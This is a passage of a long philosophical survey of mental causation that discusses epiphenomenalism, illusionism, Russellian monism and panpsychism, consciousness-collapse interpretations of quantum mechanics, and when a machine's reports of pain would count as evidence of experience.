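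Chalmers has a better reply: a belief about one's pain can contain the pain. His twin doesn't share that belief in the full sense of "belief", only the disposition to say the same things. The comparison with the juror fails because the juror's belief doesn't contain the evidence. This reply explains what goes on in Chalmers's mind, but not why his words are true. His fingers would have typed the same sentences even without experience, and only the laws connecting brains with experience ensure that the sentences are right. An epiphenomenalist therefore needs acquaintance to explain how people know what they feel, and something like Robinson's reply to explain why anyone else should believe them.

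Memory requires a similar combination, because nobody is acquainted today with yesterday's toothache. Chalmers suggests that the toothache justified a belief yesterday, and that the brain state underlying that belief caused the brain state underlying today's belief. If somebody insists that people can remember only what has affected them, Chalmers is willing to say that we "pseudo-remember" our experiences.

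### Dualism about the thinker as well

Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment*, thinks the paradox arises only for someone who is a dualist about experience but a physicalist about the person who has it. On that combination of views, you are just a body and your beliefs are just brain states, so an experience that affects no bodies makes no difference to you. Yetter-Chappell sees no reason for a dualist to accept this, and holds instead that experiences partly make up the thinker, and that noticing an itch, wondering what caused it and wanting it to stop all partly consist of experience.

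This lets her reject a crucial step in the paradox, the claim that her zombie twin forms the same judgment by the same mechanism. When she thinks "Itchiness feels like this", the itch is part of the thought, so the twin can't have that thought. The mechanisms also differ, because hers includes the laws by which her brain produces experience, and the twin's world has no such laws.

Yetter-Chappell also answers Kirk's argument that nobody could be in contact with inert experiences. One version of the argument replaces the pictures on the soles of Zob's feet with tiny patterns of electricity that our brains produce without our knowing. She replies that these patterns are not parts of anyone's mind, whereas qualia are by nature the sort of thing that makes up a subject and presents the world to it.

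This position is consistent, and it answers the charge that epiphenomenalists can't think about their experiences. However, saying that qualia have this nature describes how they differ from the electrical patterns but doesn't explain much. The view also makes more of the mind causally inert. When Yetter-Chappell says that she has noticed an itch, neither the itch nor her conscious noticing of it causes her to say so. Yudkowsky could therefore still complain about her handout, even if there were nothing wrong with her thoughts.

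### Explaining why people find consciousness puzzling

If physical processes produce everything people say about consciousness, scientists should be able to find out which ones. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all. The meta-problem, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Saying "I can't see how this feeling could be physical" is behaviour, and researchers can explain it as they explain other behaviour, by finding the mechanism that produces it. Chalmers asks for an explanation that doesn't mention experience, so that people can work on it whether or not they believe experience exists.

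Researchers know little about how common the puzzlement is. Chalmers cites work by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, who found that people judge matters of subjective experience and private access relatively hard for science to explain. Some of the puzzlement may come from language. *Zombie Intuitions*, an experimental study, found that people's responses differed depending on whether the imaginary being was called a "zombie" or a "duplicate", apparently because of the usual associations of the word "zombie". This is a good reason to distrust quick reactions to the word, but it doesn't explain why people can wonder, without thinking of zombies, whether their green might be someone else's red.

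One possible mechanism is that introspection doesn't show us how our own minds work. Chalmers's earlier book describes a machine that sees a red tricycle. If asked how it knows that the tricycle is red, the machine would say that the tricycle just looks red. It would be unlikely to reply that sensors 78 to 84 are active, because giving it such detailed knowledge of its own parts would be inefficient. If it could reflect, it might start to wonder why red looks that way.

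David Armstrong compared the resulting mistake to a stage illusion in which a sheet hides a woman's head. The audience can't see her head and seems to see that she has none. Similarly, people fail to notice that their experiences are brain processes, and seem to notice that they are not. Chalmers objects that we don't usually make this leap. When somebody blocks our view of another person's head, we don't think the person is headless. Most people have no idea how their computer works, but it doesn't seem non-physical to them. Introspection doesn't reveal the mechanism behind a belief either, yet the belief that Canberra is in Australia seems much less mysterious than a pain.

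Derk Pereboom and others have proposed another mechanism, by analogy with colour vision. Surfaces reflect light in complicated ways, and the visual system represents little of this physics. It seems to represent surfaces that affect it similarly as having a simple quality, such as redness, whether or not anything in the surface corresponds to that quality. The brain may keep track of its own states in the same way, by representing them as having simple qualities. These qualities would seem irreducible to anything physical because the representation contains no information about neurons.

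This better explains the difference between pains and beliefs. The brain can represent a belief by its content, for example that the cat is on the mat, so it needs no special quality for it. But a difference between pain and colour remains unexplained. Many people can accept that tomatoes lack the simple redness they seem to have, but hardly anyone can accept that pains don't feel like anything. François Kammerer has pressed this point, and Chalmers thinks a good theory has to explain this difference.

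The meta-problem is also a test for theories that say which mechanism underlies experience. The right mechanism should help explain what people say about experience. Integrated information theory does badly on this test, because a feedforward system with no integrated information could produce the same statements. Theories based on broadcasting information do somewhat better, since a person can report only information that reaches the systems for speech. But a brain could broadcast the information that there is a tricycle without producing any judgement that seeing it is mysterious.

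### Illusionism and the debunking argument

Illusionists think that once we have explained why people believe in phenomenal consciousness, there is nothing more to explain. Frankish holds that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Dennett compares it to the folders on a computer screen, which are useful to the user although there are no folders inside the machine.

Some illusionists make a weaker claim, that experience exists but lacks a feature it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Chalmers argues that this leaves the hard problem in place, because even if experience is physical, we can still ask why there is something it is like to have a brain. So illusionists who want to dissolve the problem have to say that there is nothing it is like to have one.

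Many philosophers think it is incoherent to say that experience only seems to exist, because if it seems to you that you are in pain, that seeming is itself an experience. Maung (2023) sets out this argument and the illusionist's answer in *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*. It may seem incredible to you that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are stars in the observable universe. That seeming is a judgment and needn't have any particular feel. Illusionists say that experience seems to exist only in this sense, which makes their view coherent, even if it is hard to believe.

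Maung replies, correctly, that explaining a judgment doesn't show that it is false. Maung also argues that experience can occur without judgments about it. A newborn baby has experiences but no opinions about them. If the bulb above a white box slowly turns from white to red, you go on judging the box to be white although it comes to look red. These examples are less effective than the first point, because an illusionist will deny that the baby has phenomenal consciousness, and can say that your visual system registers the change of light and disposes you to judge that the box now looks red.

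To get from the meta-problem to illusionism, an illusionist needs a reason to think that our beliefs about experience are unjustified as well as explicable. Chalmers formulates one as a debunking argument:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

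People argue similarly about religion, saying that if fear of death and the need for community explain why people believe in gods, the belief is no evidence that gods exist. Chalmers answers that people supposed there were gods largely to explain other things, such as the apparent design of living creatures, so belief in gods loses support when something else explains those things. Belief in pain is different because nobody came to it in order to explain something else.

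The word "independent" also obscures a weakness in the debunking argument. A physicist could explain your belief that there is a table in the room by describing particles and light, without mentioning the table. Your belief would still be justified, because those particles make up the table and the table caused your belief. Similarly, if physicalists are right, a physical explanation of your belief that you are in pain describes the pain under another name, so it doesn't undermine the belief. Epiphenomenalists can't give this answer and have to rely on acquaintance instead. Even then, Chalmers admits to some discomfort, because if the structure of our brains explains our beliefs about experience so well, it looks like luck that experience comes with that structure.

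Chalmers's main argument against illusionism is much simpler. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain. But people sometimes do feel pain, so strong illusionism is false. He models this on G. E. Moore, who argued that there is an external world by pointing to his hands. An illusionist will answer that illusionism predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is the pain, not the fact that he finds it obvious. A realist can then say we are more certain that people feel pain than we are of any premise in an argument that they don't.

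This reply is reasonable, even though Chalmers's zombie twin would give it too. The twin would be wrong, but that doesn't make it irrational for someone who is in pain to trust the pain. But the reply supports less than realists sometimes suppose. Someone with a toothache can be certain that it hurts without being certain that the hurting is non-physical, or that a physical duplicate could lack it. Chalmers finds illusionism more appealing than most physicalist views, and thinks neither illusionists nor realists have yet given a satisfactory answer to the charge that their view is absurd.

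### When a machine's report would be evidence

On each of these views, if a machine says "I am in pain", we have to ask what produced the words, but what we should look for depends on the view.

| View | When the report is evidence |
|---|---|
| Physicalism | When a state of the kind that is pain caused the words |
| Epiphenomenalism | When the process that caused the words also produces pain under the actual laws of nature |
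| Interactionist dualism | When a non-physical pain helped to cause the words |
| Illusionism | Never evidence of phenomenal consciousness, but evidence of how the machine represents itself if such representations caused the words |

Acquaintance doesn't help anyone else interpret the report. If the machine is in pain, its pain might justify its own belief, but another machine could produce the same words without pain. Chalmers accepts the same limit for people, since he and his zombie twin are identical from the outside. We trust each other's reports partly because our brains are alike, so whatever connects the words with the feeling in one person probably does so in another. On Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, that reasoning would extend to a silicon copy of a brain, but it doesn't extend to a machine organised quite differently.

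On every view, a machine's reports of consciousness are weaker evidence if it learned from human writing. If a language model is only reproducing patterns in what people wrote about pain, we might learn something about those people from its words, but little about the model. The same words would be better evidence if they changed when the state they described was changed, and if the machine had not simply learned from people when to say them. Wu and Xiao's 2026 experiment met a modest version of this standard, although nothing in their agents' signals suggested that an agent found its own state puzzling.

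Aaron Sloman, Victor Argonov, and Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have therefore proposed versions of a test for whether a machine becomes puzzled about consciousness without having learned to be. Chalmers urges caution, because Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have written a small program that uses a theorem prover to produce reports about consciousness with some of the structure of ours, and it is so simple that most people would deny that it is conscious. For a realist, this means that puzzlement alone is poor evidence of experience. An illusionist could take the same program as a first sketch of what happens in people, and ask how much more a machine would need before we should care about its pains as we care about our own.

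## Russellian monism and panpsychism: experience as what underlies physical causes

Two electrons push each other apart because both have negative charge. If you ask a physicist what negative charge is, they will tell you that it repels other negative charges and attracts positive ones. If you then ask what positive charge is, you will get the same kind of answer. The theory is extremely accurate, but it only describes how things affect one another.

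To call a glass fragile is to say what would happen if someone dropped it. We expect something about the glass itself to explain this, such as how its atoms bond, but chemists also describe those bonds by what they do. Many philosophers think we can't keep explaining dispositions like fragility by further dispositions forever, and that some intrinsic property, which they call a quiddity, must underlie even the most basic ones, such as charge. Anyone who thinks nature could consist only of dispositions has no reason to believe in quiddities.

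Russellian monists think that quiddities make up experience. Bertrand Russell suggested something similar in 1927, though it is unclear whether he held the modern view. Russellian monism appeals partly because we seem to know what pain is like in itself, not just what it does. If physics leaves out the intrinsic nature of matter, experience could be that nature.

### Panpsychism and panprotopsychism

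On the panpsychist version, quiddities are experiences, so there is something it is like to be an electron, or at least some kind of basic particle. These experiences would presumably be extremely simple. Panpsychists need not believe that a table has experiences even if its particles do, just as a crowd need not see anything even if each person in it can.

Panprotopsychists think that particles have no experiences, but that their quiddities make up experience when combined in the right way. Ordinary physicalists also think that experience comes from things that lack it. Chalmers distinguishes panprotopsychism from their view by requiring that the quiddities are not structural, and that someone who knew all about them and their arrangement could work out by reasoning alone which experiences they produce.

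It is hard to say what such a quiddity would be like. Alter and Coleman mention two proposals in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*. Derk Pereboom suggests perfect solidity, an idea from John Locke, which would explain why one thing can't pass through another. Coleman suggests qualities such as redness, which could exist without anyone experiencing them.

If these properties count as physical, panprotopsychism is a kind of physicalism. Kevin Morris and Christopher Devlin Brown doubt that they do, because they seem to be defined by their role in producing experience. Alter and Coleman reply that we can identify something by its role without that role being part of its nature. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier identified Neptune as the cause of irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but Neptune would have been the same planet if Uranus had not existed.

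### How experience is supposed to gain effects

Unlike interactionist dualists, Russellian monists don't have to find a gap in the physical causes of a movement for a pain to fill. They accept every cause that a physiologist would list for the woman taking her hand off the radiator, and they leave the equations of physics unchanged. But they add that those causes could not operate unless something had charge and mass, and that what has them is, or makes up, experience. *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism* (Alter and Coleman, 2018) describes the view as enriching the basis of the physical chain of causes without putting gaps in it.

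Russellian monism is also meant to answer Kim's exclusion argument, which treats a non-physical pain and brain activity as competing causes. We don't usually think that a glass's fragility competes with its atomic bonds to explain why it broke. If experience underlies the brain's physical dispositions as the bonds underlie fragility, experience and brain activity don't compete either. The view therefore attracts people who accept the zombie argument but can't believe that pain has no effects.

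### Howell's objection

Howell (2014) argues in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation* that on this view experience causes things, but not because of how it feels. Suppose, for simplicity, that the quiddities are R, an experience of red, and G, an experience of green. Howell compares three possible worlds.

| World | What underlies negative charge | What R does there |
|---|---|---|
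| 1 | R | Makes things repel other negative charges |
| 2 | G | Underlies a kind of spin instead |
| 3 | Either R or G | Exactly what G does |

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. R feels the same in worlds 1 and 2 but has different effects.
2. R and G feel different in world 3 but have the same effects.
3. So how a quiddity feels and what it does can vary independently, and something about it other than the feeling must explain its effects.
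4. That other aspect is enough to produce all the physical effects.
5. So the feeling makes no contribution of its own.

One might object that being replaceable doesn't make something powerless. Barack Obama had the powers of the presidency, even though Mitt Romney would have had them if he had won. Howell agrees, but says that Obama had them because he was president, not because he was Obama. Similarly, R would repel electrons because of the role it plays, not because it is an experience of red.

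A Russellian monist might also reject the third step and say that the laws of nature just give R its role, and nothing further about R explains it. Howell replies that this removes the reason for believing in quiddities. People introduced them because they thought that something must explain why an electron has its dispositions. If R can have its role with no further explanation, an electron could have its charge without one too, and we wouldn't need R.

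### Whether a replaceable cause is idle

Alter and Coleman (2019) argue in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation* that the objection confuses two kinds of possibility. Perhaps G could have underlain negative charge under different laws, but it doesn't follow that R does nothing under the actual laws. Similarly, striking a match causes a flame even if it would not do so under other possible laws.

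Russellian monists allow that a quiddity R would plausibly be idle if another quiddity, G, could take its place under the *actual* laws. When a red brick breaks a window, its redness is idle in this way, since a yellow brick would break the window under the same laws. But Russellian monists count the laws that connect quiddities with dispositions among the laws of nature. If those laws connect negative charge with R alone, no other quiddity can take R's place under the actual laws.

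Hashemi (2024), in *A Panpsychist Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, objects that this misses Howell's point. The relevant worlds have exactly the same physical behaviour and differ only in their quiddities and the laws about them. If we can change both without changing what anything does, the feeling still seems to make no difference.

Alter and Coleman seem to have the stronger argument. A quality isn't idle just because another could have done the same job, and Lewis's argument about the taste of Vegemite also failed to show that it is. But their reply gives Russellian monists less than they wanted. If only a law connects R with repulsion, another law could have connected it with attraction. If the woman's pain works in the same way, it helps to move her hand, but a delightful feeling could have moved it just as well. James's question of why harmful things hurt therefore remains. Alter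 and Coleman note that such laws may look as arbitrary as the ones dualists use to connect brains with minds, and that this is a reason to treat the link as necessary.

### Making the link necessary

If R had to underlie negative charge, and nothing else could, Howell's other worlds would be impossible. Both conditions are needed. If R had to underlie negative charge but something else could too, G could still take R's place in another world.

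Howell accepts that a necessary link might answer his objection, but thinks it would remove the reason for holding the view. People become Russellian monists because they can conceive of a brain without experience and infer that such a brain is possible. They can also conceive of experience without anything physical, as Descartes did. If they say that this is conceivable but impossible, a physicalist can say the same about zombies.

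Alter and Coleman answer that Russellian monists need only the claim that structure by itself doesn't guarantee experience, and don't need zombies to be possible. People who try to imagine a zombie may be imagining only a structural duplicate, which has a person's dispositions but not the same quiddities. If dispositions and quiddities are necessarily linked, even such a duplicate is impossible, and it seems possible only because we know almost nothing about quiddities. A physicalist who thinks structure is all there is can't appeal to this ignorance.

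This position is consistent, but as Alter and Coleman acknowledge, Russellian monism explains less the more it depends on facts about quiddities that nobody knows. That is a drawback for a view they offer as a better framework for explaining experience.

### Powerful qualities

Charlie Martin and John Heil have a more general reason for thinking that qualities and dispositions can't be separated. They hold that every property is both a quality and a disposition, and that the two are the same thing. A ball's roundness, for example, is a quality we can see, and it also disposes the ball to roll.

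Alexander Carruth argues in *Powerful Qualities, Zombies and Inconceivability* that the idea of a zombie is contradictory if properties are powerful qualities, meaning that a thing's dispositions are its qualities. Carruth takes "physical" in Chalmers's argument to refer to structure and dynamics, and understands these as dispositions. Since experiences are qualities, a zombie would have all your dispositions but lack some of your qualities, which this view rules out. The same reasoning excludes a physical twin who sees blue where you see red. The arguments for powerful qualities don't rely on experiments, so Carruth concludes that zombies fail the strict test of conceivability.

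People may think they can conceive of zombies because they can picture a body and add that it feels nothing. The Brains Blog's *Can we really imagine zombies?* quotes Carruth's comparison with a mechanical clock. You can picture an exact duplicate of a clock and tell yourself that its hands run backwards, but they can't run backwards if every gear and spring is the same and works in the same way.

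Carruth treats experiences as only some of the qualities in the world, so this view isn't panpsychism. An electron's charge, for example, could be a quality without being an experience.

Henry Taylor, who also defends powerful qualities, objects that the argument treats "physical" and "dispositional" as equivalent. A dualist might believe in a mind whose powers no physicist could ever study, and including powers would not make that view physicalism. On that view, a zombie would lack some non-physical powers along with the experiences they are identical to, so it would not share all your dispositions and there would be no contradiction. The objection seems right. Powerful qualities rule out zombies if experiences are qualities of the brain's physical properties, but dualists deny that they are.

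Taylor puts the view to a different use in *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Concepts, and the New Challenge to Physicalism*, arguing that it helps to explain how a physical concept and a phenomenal concept could each reveal something substantial about the same experience. That would support physicalists who think zombies are conceivable but impossible.

### Phenomenal powers

On the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's phenomenal powers view, pain makes its subject try to avoid it because of how it feels, and no separate law has to connect the feeling to the attempt. Someone who knows what agony is like can understand why it makes people pull away, whereas nobody could learn just by looking at a billiard ball that it would set another one moving.

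If Mørch is right, a feeling exactly like agony could not, by its nature, attract people, so it could not have the different effect Howell imagines for it in another world. The view also answers James's question. Pain could have evolved to keep animals away from fire because pain, unlike pleasure, is suited to doing that.

People sometimes put up with pain or seek it out. A runner may keep going on a blistered foot, but she has a stronger reason to finish the race, and the view implies only that the pain gives her some inclination to stop. Patients with pain asymbolia are a more difficult case because they say they feel pain but don't mind it. Mørch's defenders could say that such patients have lost the part of pain that hurts, though this makes the view harder to test.

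The view is also hard to extend from people to particles. We can understand why pain would make someone withdraw, but no feeling we know of explains why the force between two electrons falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles.

The phenomenal powers view doesn't by itself rule out zombies. On this view, pain can't occur without its power, but something that isn't an experience might have the same power. Ruling that out requires the further claim that only experiences can be powers. Mørch has argued for something close to this, on the grounds that we seem to understand how one thing makes another happen only in our own experience. But that may reflect how little we know about other causes.

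### One property with two aspects

Hashemi tries to avoid Howell's objection without requiring that causes necessitate their effects. On this version of panpsychism, there is only one kind of basic property, and its mental and physical aspects are two true ways of describing what it is. Hashemi compares it to the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. The whole property has effects, but neither aspect does by itself. The aspects can't separate, so the feeling can't change while the disposition stays the same. Zombies are impossible, but we can conceive of them because we can use the physical description without the mental one.

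This rules out the replacement by definition, but it doesn't explain why a particular feeling goes with a particular disposition. Howell could still ask whether the property has its effects because of how it feels. The account of zombies is also close to the phenomenal concept strategy, which physicalists already use. Hashemi therefore needs another reason to prefer panpsychism to physicalism.

### The combination problem

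Suppose that the particles in the woman's brain have experiences, and that these experiences help to produce every movement she makes. We still need to know how they add up to her pain. William James imagined giving each of twelve people one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each person thinks about their word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. The problem of explaining how small experiences could make up a larger one is called the combination problem.

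The combination problem is how the experiences of particles could add up to a person's experience. Panpsychists usually treat it as a problem about explaining consciousness, but it is also a problem about causation, because it bears on whether a person's pain moves her hand. If the experiences of her particles are already enough to move it, the exclusion argument applies to her pain again, with those experiences in place of brain activity.

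The usual answer is that her pain inherits its effects from the quiddities that make it up. A wall gets its weight from its bricks, and if it falls on a car, the wall and the bricks are not rival causes of the damage. But nobody can yet see why tiny experiences would make a pain, whereas we can see why the bricks' weights add up to the wall's. Alter and Coleman say that explaining the inheritance is a difficult problem that may have no adequate solution, and they don't attempt one.

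Some philosophers have turned this into a version of the zombie argument. It seems conceivable that every particle in the woman's brain has its own experience while she has none. If being conceivable is enough to show that this is possible, the particles' experiences don't guarantee that she has any.

A panpsychist might instead say that a person's pain is something new, with effects beyond those of the particles' experiences. Howell points out that this either violates closure or gives the person's movements two sufficient causes, the same choice dualists faced. Or the panpsychist could call it a basic fact that certain small experiences yield a certain pain, but a dualist can equally call it a basic law that certain brain activity yields that pain. Until someone explains how experiences combine, panpsychism has no clear advantage over dualism in explaining why people do what they do.

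### An objection from physics

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that panpsychists face a dilemma. If the mental properties of particles change how the particles behave, the known laws of physics are wrong, even though those laws have passed extremely precise tests in the conditions found in human brains. If these properties don't affect the particles' behavior, it is hard to see how they help explain anything, including what people say about their experiences.

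Physics leaves little room for extra properties, as atoms illustrate. Each atomic orbital holds at most two electrons, one for each direction of spin. If every electron could also be in either of two experiential states, each orbital could hold four, and chemistry would be very different.

Russellian monists can answer that experience is what charge and spin are in themselves, not an extra property added to them, so it is no surprise that it doesn't appear in the equations. On their view, the equations can be accurate whatever these intrinsic natures, or quiddities, are, but charge and spin must have some intrinsic nature to produce effects. This is a good answer to the objection that the view conflicts with physics. But it also means that no experiment on particles could support the view, because the equations would be the same if the quiddities had nothing to do with experience. The case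 for it has to rest on the arguments that structure can't explain experience.

### What follows for a functional duplicate

For a Russellian monist, having the same structure doesn't by itself guarantee having the same experience. If there could be a world with different quiddities, a being there might share all of the woman's dispositions but feel something else or nothing at all.

A silicon copy of her brain in our own world would be made of the same kinds of electrons and quarks as her brain, so if her particles have experiences, the copy's do too. But a stone's particles would also have them, and few panpsychists think that a stone has a single experience of its own. Whether there is anything it is like to be the copy therefore depends on what makes the particles' experiences combine into those of one subject.

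If particles' experiences combine wherever parts affect one another as neurons do, the copy would have a unified experience. That experience would match hers only if the organisation of the quiddities mattered more than their details. If combination instead requires a certain kind of physical unity, as integrated information theory might imply, the copy could behave exactly as she does while only its particles had any experience. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time would, if it works, support the view that organisation matters more, but a panpsychist who rejects the argument can consistently deny that the copy feels the heat of the radiator.

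## Interactionist dualism and the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function

Interactionist dualists can't leave the equations of physics unchanged as easily as Russellian monists can. To say that the woman's pain makes her take her hand off the radiator, they need a gap in the physical causes of that movement for the pain to fill, and physiologists have found none in the working of nerve cells. Some dualists look for one in quantum mechanics, because physicists disagree about what happens during a measurement.

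### Superposition and the measurement problem

*The Quantum Measurement Problem* (Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti, 2025) illustrates superposition with the ammonia molecule, a pyramid whose nitrogen atom is either above or below a triangle of hydrogen atoms. Quantum mechanics also allows a superposition of the two, in which the molecule is not definitely up or definitely down. The two parts of a superposition can interfere with each other, as overlapping waves do, so it is more than ignorance about which state the molecule is in. Physicists have observed such interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms.

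The wave function describes a superposition by giving each possibility a number, its amplitude. If nothing disturbs the molecule, its wave function changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which involves no chance. But anyone who measures the molecule finds it either up or down. The Born rule gives the chance of each result as the square of the size of its amplitude. A second measurement straight afterwards gives the same result, as if the other possibility had disappeared. Physicists call this change from a superposition to a single result the collapse of the wave function.

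Standard quantum mechanics does not specify what counts as a measurement. A measuring device consists of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation should apply to it too. If it does, a superposed molecule will put the device into a superposition of showing "up" and showing "down". Anyone who looks at the device will then enter a superposition of seeing both results, which doesn't seem to happen. The measurement problem is to explain when and how a single result comes about.

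Decoherence is part of the explanation. As a molecule interacts with its surroundings, the interference becomes impossible to observe in practice. Tomaz and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for ammonia gas at room temperature. Decoherence explains why nobody sees chairs interfering, but not why only one of the possible results occurs.

### Consciousness as the cause of collapse

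In 1932 John von Neumann pointed out that one could place the collapse anywhere between the measured object and the observer. Most readers take Fritz London and Edmond Bauer's 1939 work to place it where the result reaches the observer's consciousness. Eugene Wigner defended a similar view in 1961. He imagined a friend who makes a measurement while Wigner doesn't know the result. If the Schrödinger equation applied to the friend as well, the friend would be in a superposition of having seen each result until Wigner asked. Wigner found this absurd because it meant the friend had been in "a state of suspended animation". He concluded that a conscious being must affect the wave function in a way that a device does not.

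In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) try to turn this into a precise theory, though they don't endorse it. On the dualist version, one law of nature connects certain brain states with experiences, and another makes experiences resist superposition. When the woman looks at a device that is in a superposition, her eye and then her brain join the superposition. Once the superposition reaches the brain states that go with experience, her experience collapses into a definite one, and her brain, the device and the molecule collapse along with it.

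Many physicists dismiss the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function because it seems to require dualism. Many philosophers dismiss interactionist dualism because it violates causal closure. Chalmers and McQueen point out that each group's objection relies on the other's. If consciousness causes collapse, physics is not causally closed, so closure is no reason to reject dualism. And if dualism is otherwise acceptable, requiring it is no reason to reject the collapse hypothesis. Their reasoning is sound, but it only removes two objections. A dualist still needs evidence that consciousness causes collapse.

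### Why nobody would ever wake up

In the simplest version of the theory, conscious states can never be in a superposition. This version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which repeated measurements stop a system from changing.

Suppose that a sleeping brain would go smoothly from unconscious to conscious in one second if nothing made it collapse. Under the Schrödinger equation it can't jump from one state to the other. It has to pass through superpositions in which the amplitude for being conscious grows from zero. Now suppose that the brain collapses n times during that second, at equal intervals. The chance that it stays unconscious throughout is

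[cos²(π/2n)]ⁿ

| Number of collapses (n) | Chance of staying unconscious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | about 78% |
| 100 | about 98% |
| 1,000 | about 99.8% |

More frequent collapses make waking less likely because the chance of waking at each one is roughly proportional to the square of the time since the last. Halving the interval doubles the number of collapses but cuts the chance of waking at each to about a quarter. If conscious states can never be in a superposition, the brain in effect collapses continuously and the chance of waking is zero. As Chalmers and McQueen put it, nobody could wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have appeared in the universe.

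Cucu (2020), in *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, suggests that consciousness might still change in jumps when the brain interacts with something else, since the resulting collapse need not return consciousness to its earlier state. But interactions also take time under the Schrödinger equation, so if any superposition of conscious states collapses immediately, it collapses before the new state has gained appreciable amplitude.

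### Gradual collapse

Chalmers and McQueen avoid the Zeno problem by making collapse gradual. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared collapse to a game between two gamblers with $100 between them. One starts with $60 and the other with $40, and they bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one has all the money. The first gambler wins 60% of the time. In the same way, the squared amplitudes in a superposition fluctuate at random until only one possibility remains, and each outcome occurs as often as the Born rule requires.

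In their version, a superposition of conscious states collapses faster the more those states differ. A superposition of two nearly identical experiences lasts longer, which gives experience time to change. If collapse is too fast, the Zeno problem returns, and if it is too slow, people spend much of their lives in superpositions of quite different experiences.

The repair allows conscious states to be superposed, and it is hard to say what that would be like. A person in a superposition of seeing a ball on the left and seeing it on the right would report only one location, at least if making the report caused a collapse, whereas a person with double vision can report seeing two things. Chalmers and McQueen think there may be something it is like to be in such a state, although nobody could notice it. Cucu doubts that even a brief superposition would go unnoticed. The repair also weakens the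 original case for the theory, since Wigner brought in consciousness because superposed experience seemed absurd.

### How much of experience has to matter

Applying the theory would require a measure of how different two conscious states are, which Chalmers and McQueen borrow from integrated information theory (IIT). In IIT, Phi measures how much consciousness a system has, and a more detailed mathematical structure represents what its experience is like. Chalmers and McQueen use this structure, but say that another precise theory of consciousness could replace IIT.

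Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, had proposed a simpler model in which only superpositions of different values of Phi collapse. Chalmers and McQueen object with the example of a person in a dark, isolated room, looking at a screen that is in a superposition of blue and green. Seeing blue and seeing green presumably involve the same amount of consciousness, so the person would stay in a superposition of seeing blue and seeing green.

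Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, replies that seeing blue and seeing green would almost certainly produce different values of Phi in a human brain, because they excite different cells and call up different memories. Even if the values matched for a moment, they would soon differ, and a tiny difference might be enough for a rapid collapse. An engineer could build a network that processed blue and green in exactly the same way, but according to IIT, both states would then have the same experience, so no different experiences would be superposed. Kent grants that some artificial networks could have different experiences with equal Phi, but nobody knows what they would experience in a superposition, and they might experience nothing.

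This is a good defence of the simpler model against the example of the screen, but Chalmers and McQueen have another objection to the model. If only Phi affects collapse, only the *amount* of consciousness has effects. Whether the woman felt pain or an equally vivid pleasure would make no difference to what her hand did, so nearly everything people care about in experience would still have no effects.

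In *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model*, Okon and Sebastián (2022) generalise their proposal from Phi to any physical property that consciousness is identical to or always accompanies. They argue that even if brains and silicon chips can both be conscious, such a property can exist in the technical sense that quantum mechanics requires, because physicists could define it by listing every conscious state. A physicalist can therefore accept the theory and hold that a complex physical property causes collapse. Chalmers and McQueen agree that their own model has a physicalist version.

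### Tests with quantum computers

This view makes predictions, unlike most views about consciousness and the physical world. If a system has experiences that make it collapse quickly, physicists who isolate it and put it in a superposition should not find the usual interference. Nobody can isolate a human being well enough to try this, but Chalmers and McQueen point out that IIT implies even very small systems are a little conscious. Physicists could therefore use a quantum computer to test the combination of IIT and fast collapse.

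The simplest such system is a feedback dyad, which has two parts, each either on or off, that swap states at every step. In the version of IIT that Chalmers and McQueen use, the dyad has the same amount of consciousness in each of its four states but a different experience in each. If physicists put it into a superposition of two of these states and found the usual interference, at least one part of the combined theory would be wrong.

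Chalmers and McQueen expect this version to fail because they expect quantum computers to produce larger and larger superpositions. They could then say that collapse is slower, that only systems above some threshold of Phi are conscious, or that IIT is wrong. That makes the general idea much harder to refute than any one version. The outlook is worst for panpsychists, because standard interference experiments already rule out the view that properties as basic as mass or charge cause quick collapse.

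In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026) designed a quantum circuit that would put the dyad into a superposition of conscious states, perhaps by sending two photons round a loop in an optical cable. They also found that the law of collapse would have to be very complicated.

In standard theories of this kind, the law contains one or more "collapse operators". Each operator assigns a number to every state, and a superposition of two states collapses faster the further apart their numbers are. With one operator, the states are like points on a line. No three points on a line are equally far apart, so if three experiences all differ equally from one another, one operator can't make all three pairs collapse at the same rate. Two operators can, because they place the states on a plane, where three points can form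 an equilateral triangle. Four equally different experiences would need three operators. McQueen and colleagues prove more generally that with too few operators, the speed of collapse can't always match the differences between experiences.

Realistic experiences would need a great many operators. In the latest version of IIT, all four states of the dyad count as the same experience, but in larger systems the structure of an experience includes "relations" between its parts. One system with three nodes has 60 relations, and one with five nodes has more than 13,000, so the law would need a corresponding number of terms. Chalmers and McQueen's original formula was no simpler. It gives 96 operators for a system of two elements and 63,488 for a system of five.

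A fundamental law with thousands of terms for a system of five parts is hard to believe, and a brain has billions of neurons. The law's complexity also weakens the claim that the theory would be easy to test, though none of this shows that the theory is false. McQueen and colleagues suspect that the same problem would arise for any theory on which an experience depends on a system's connections as well as its current activity.

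### What experience would do

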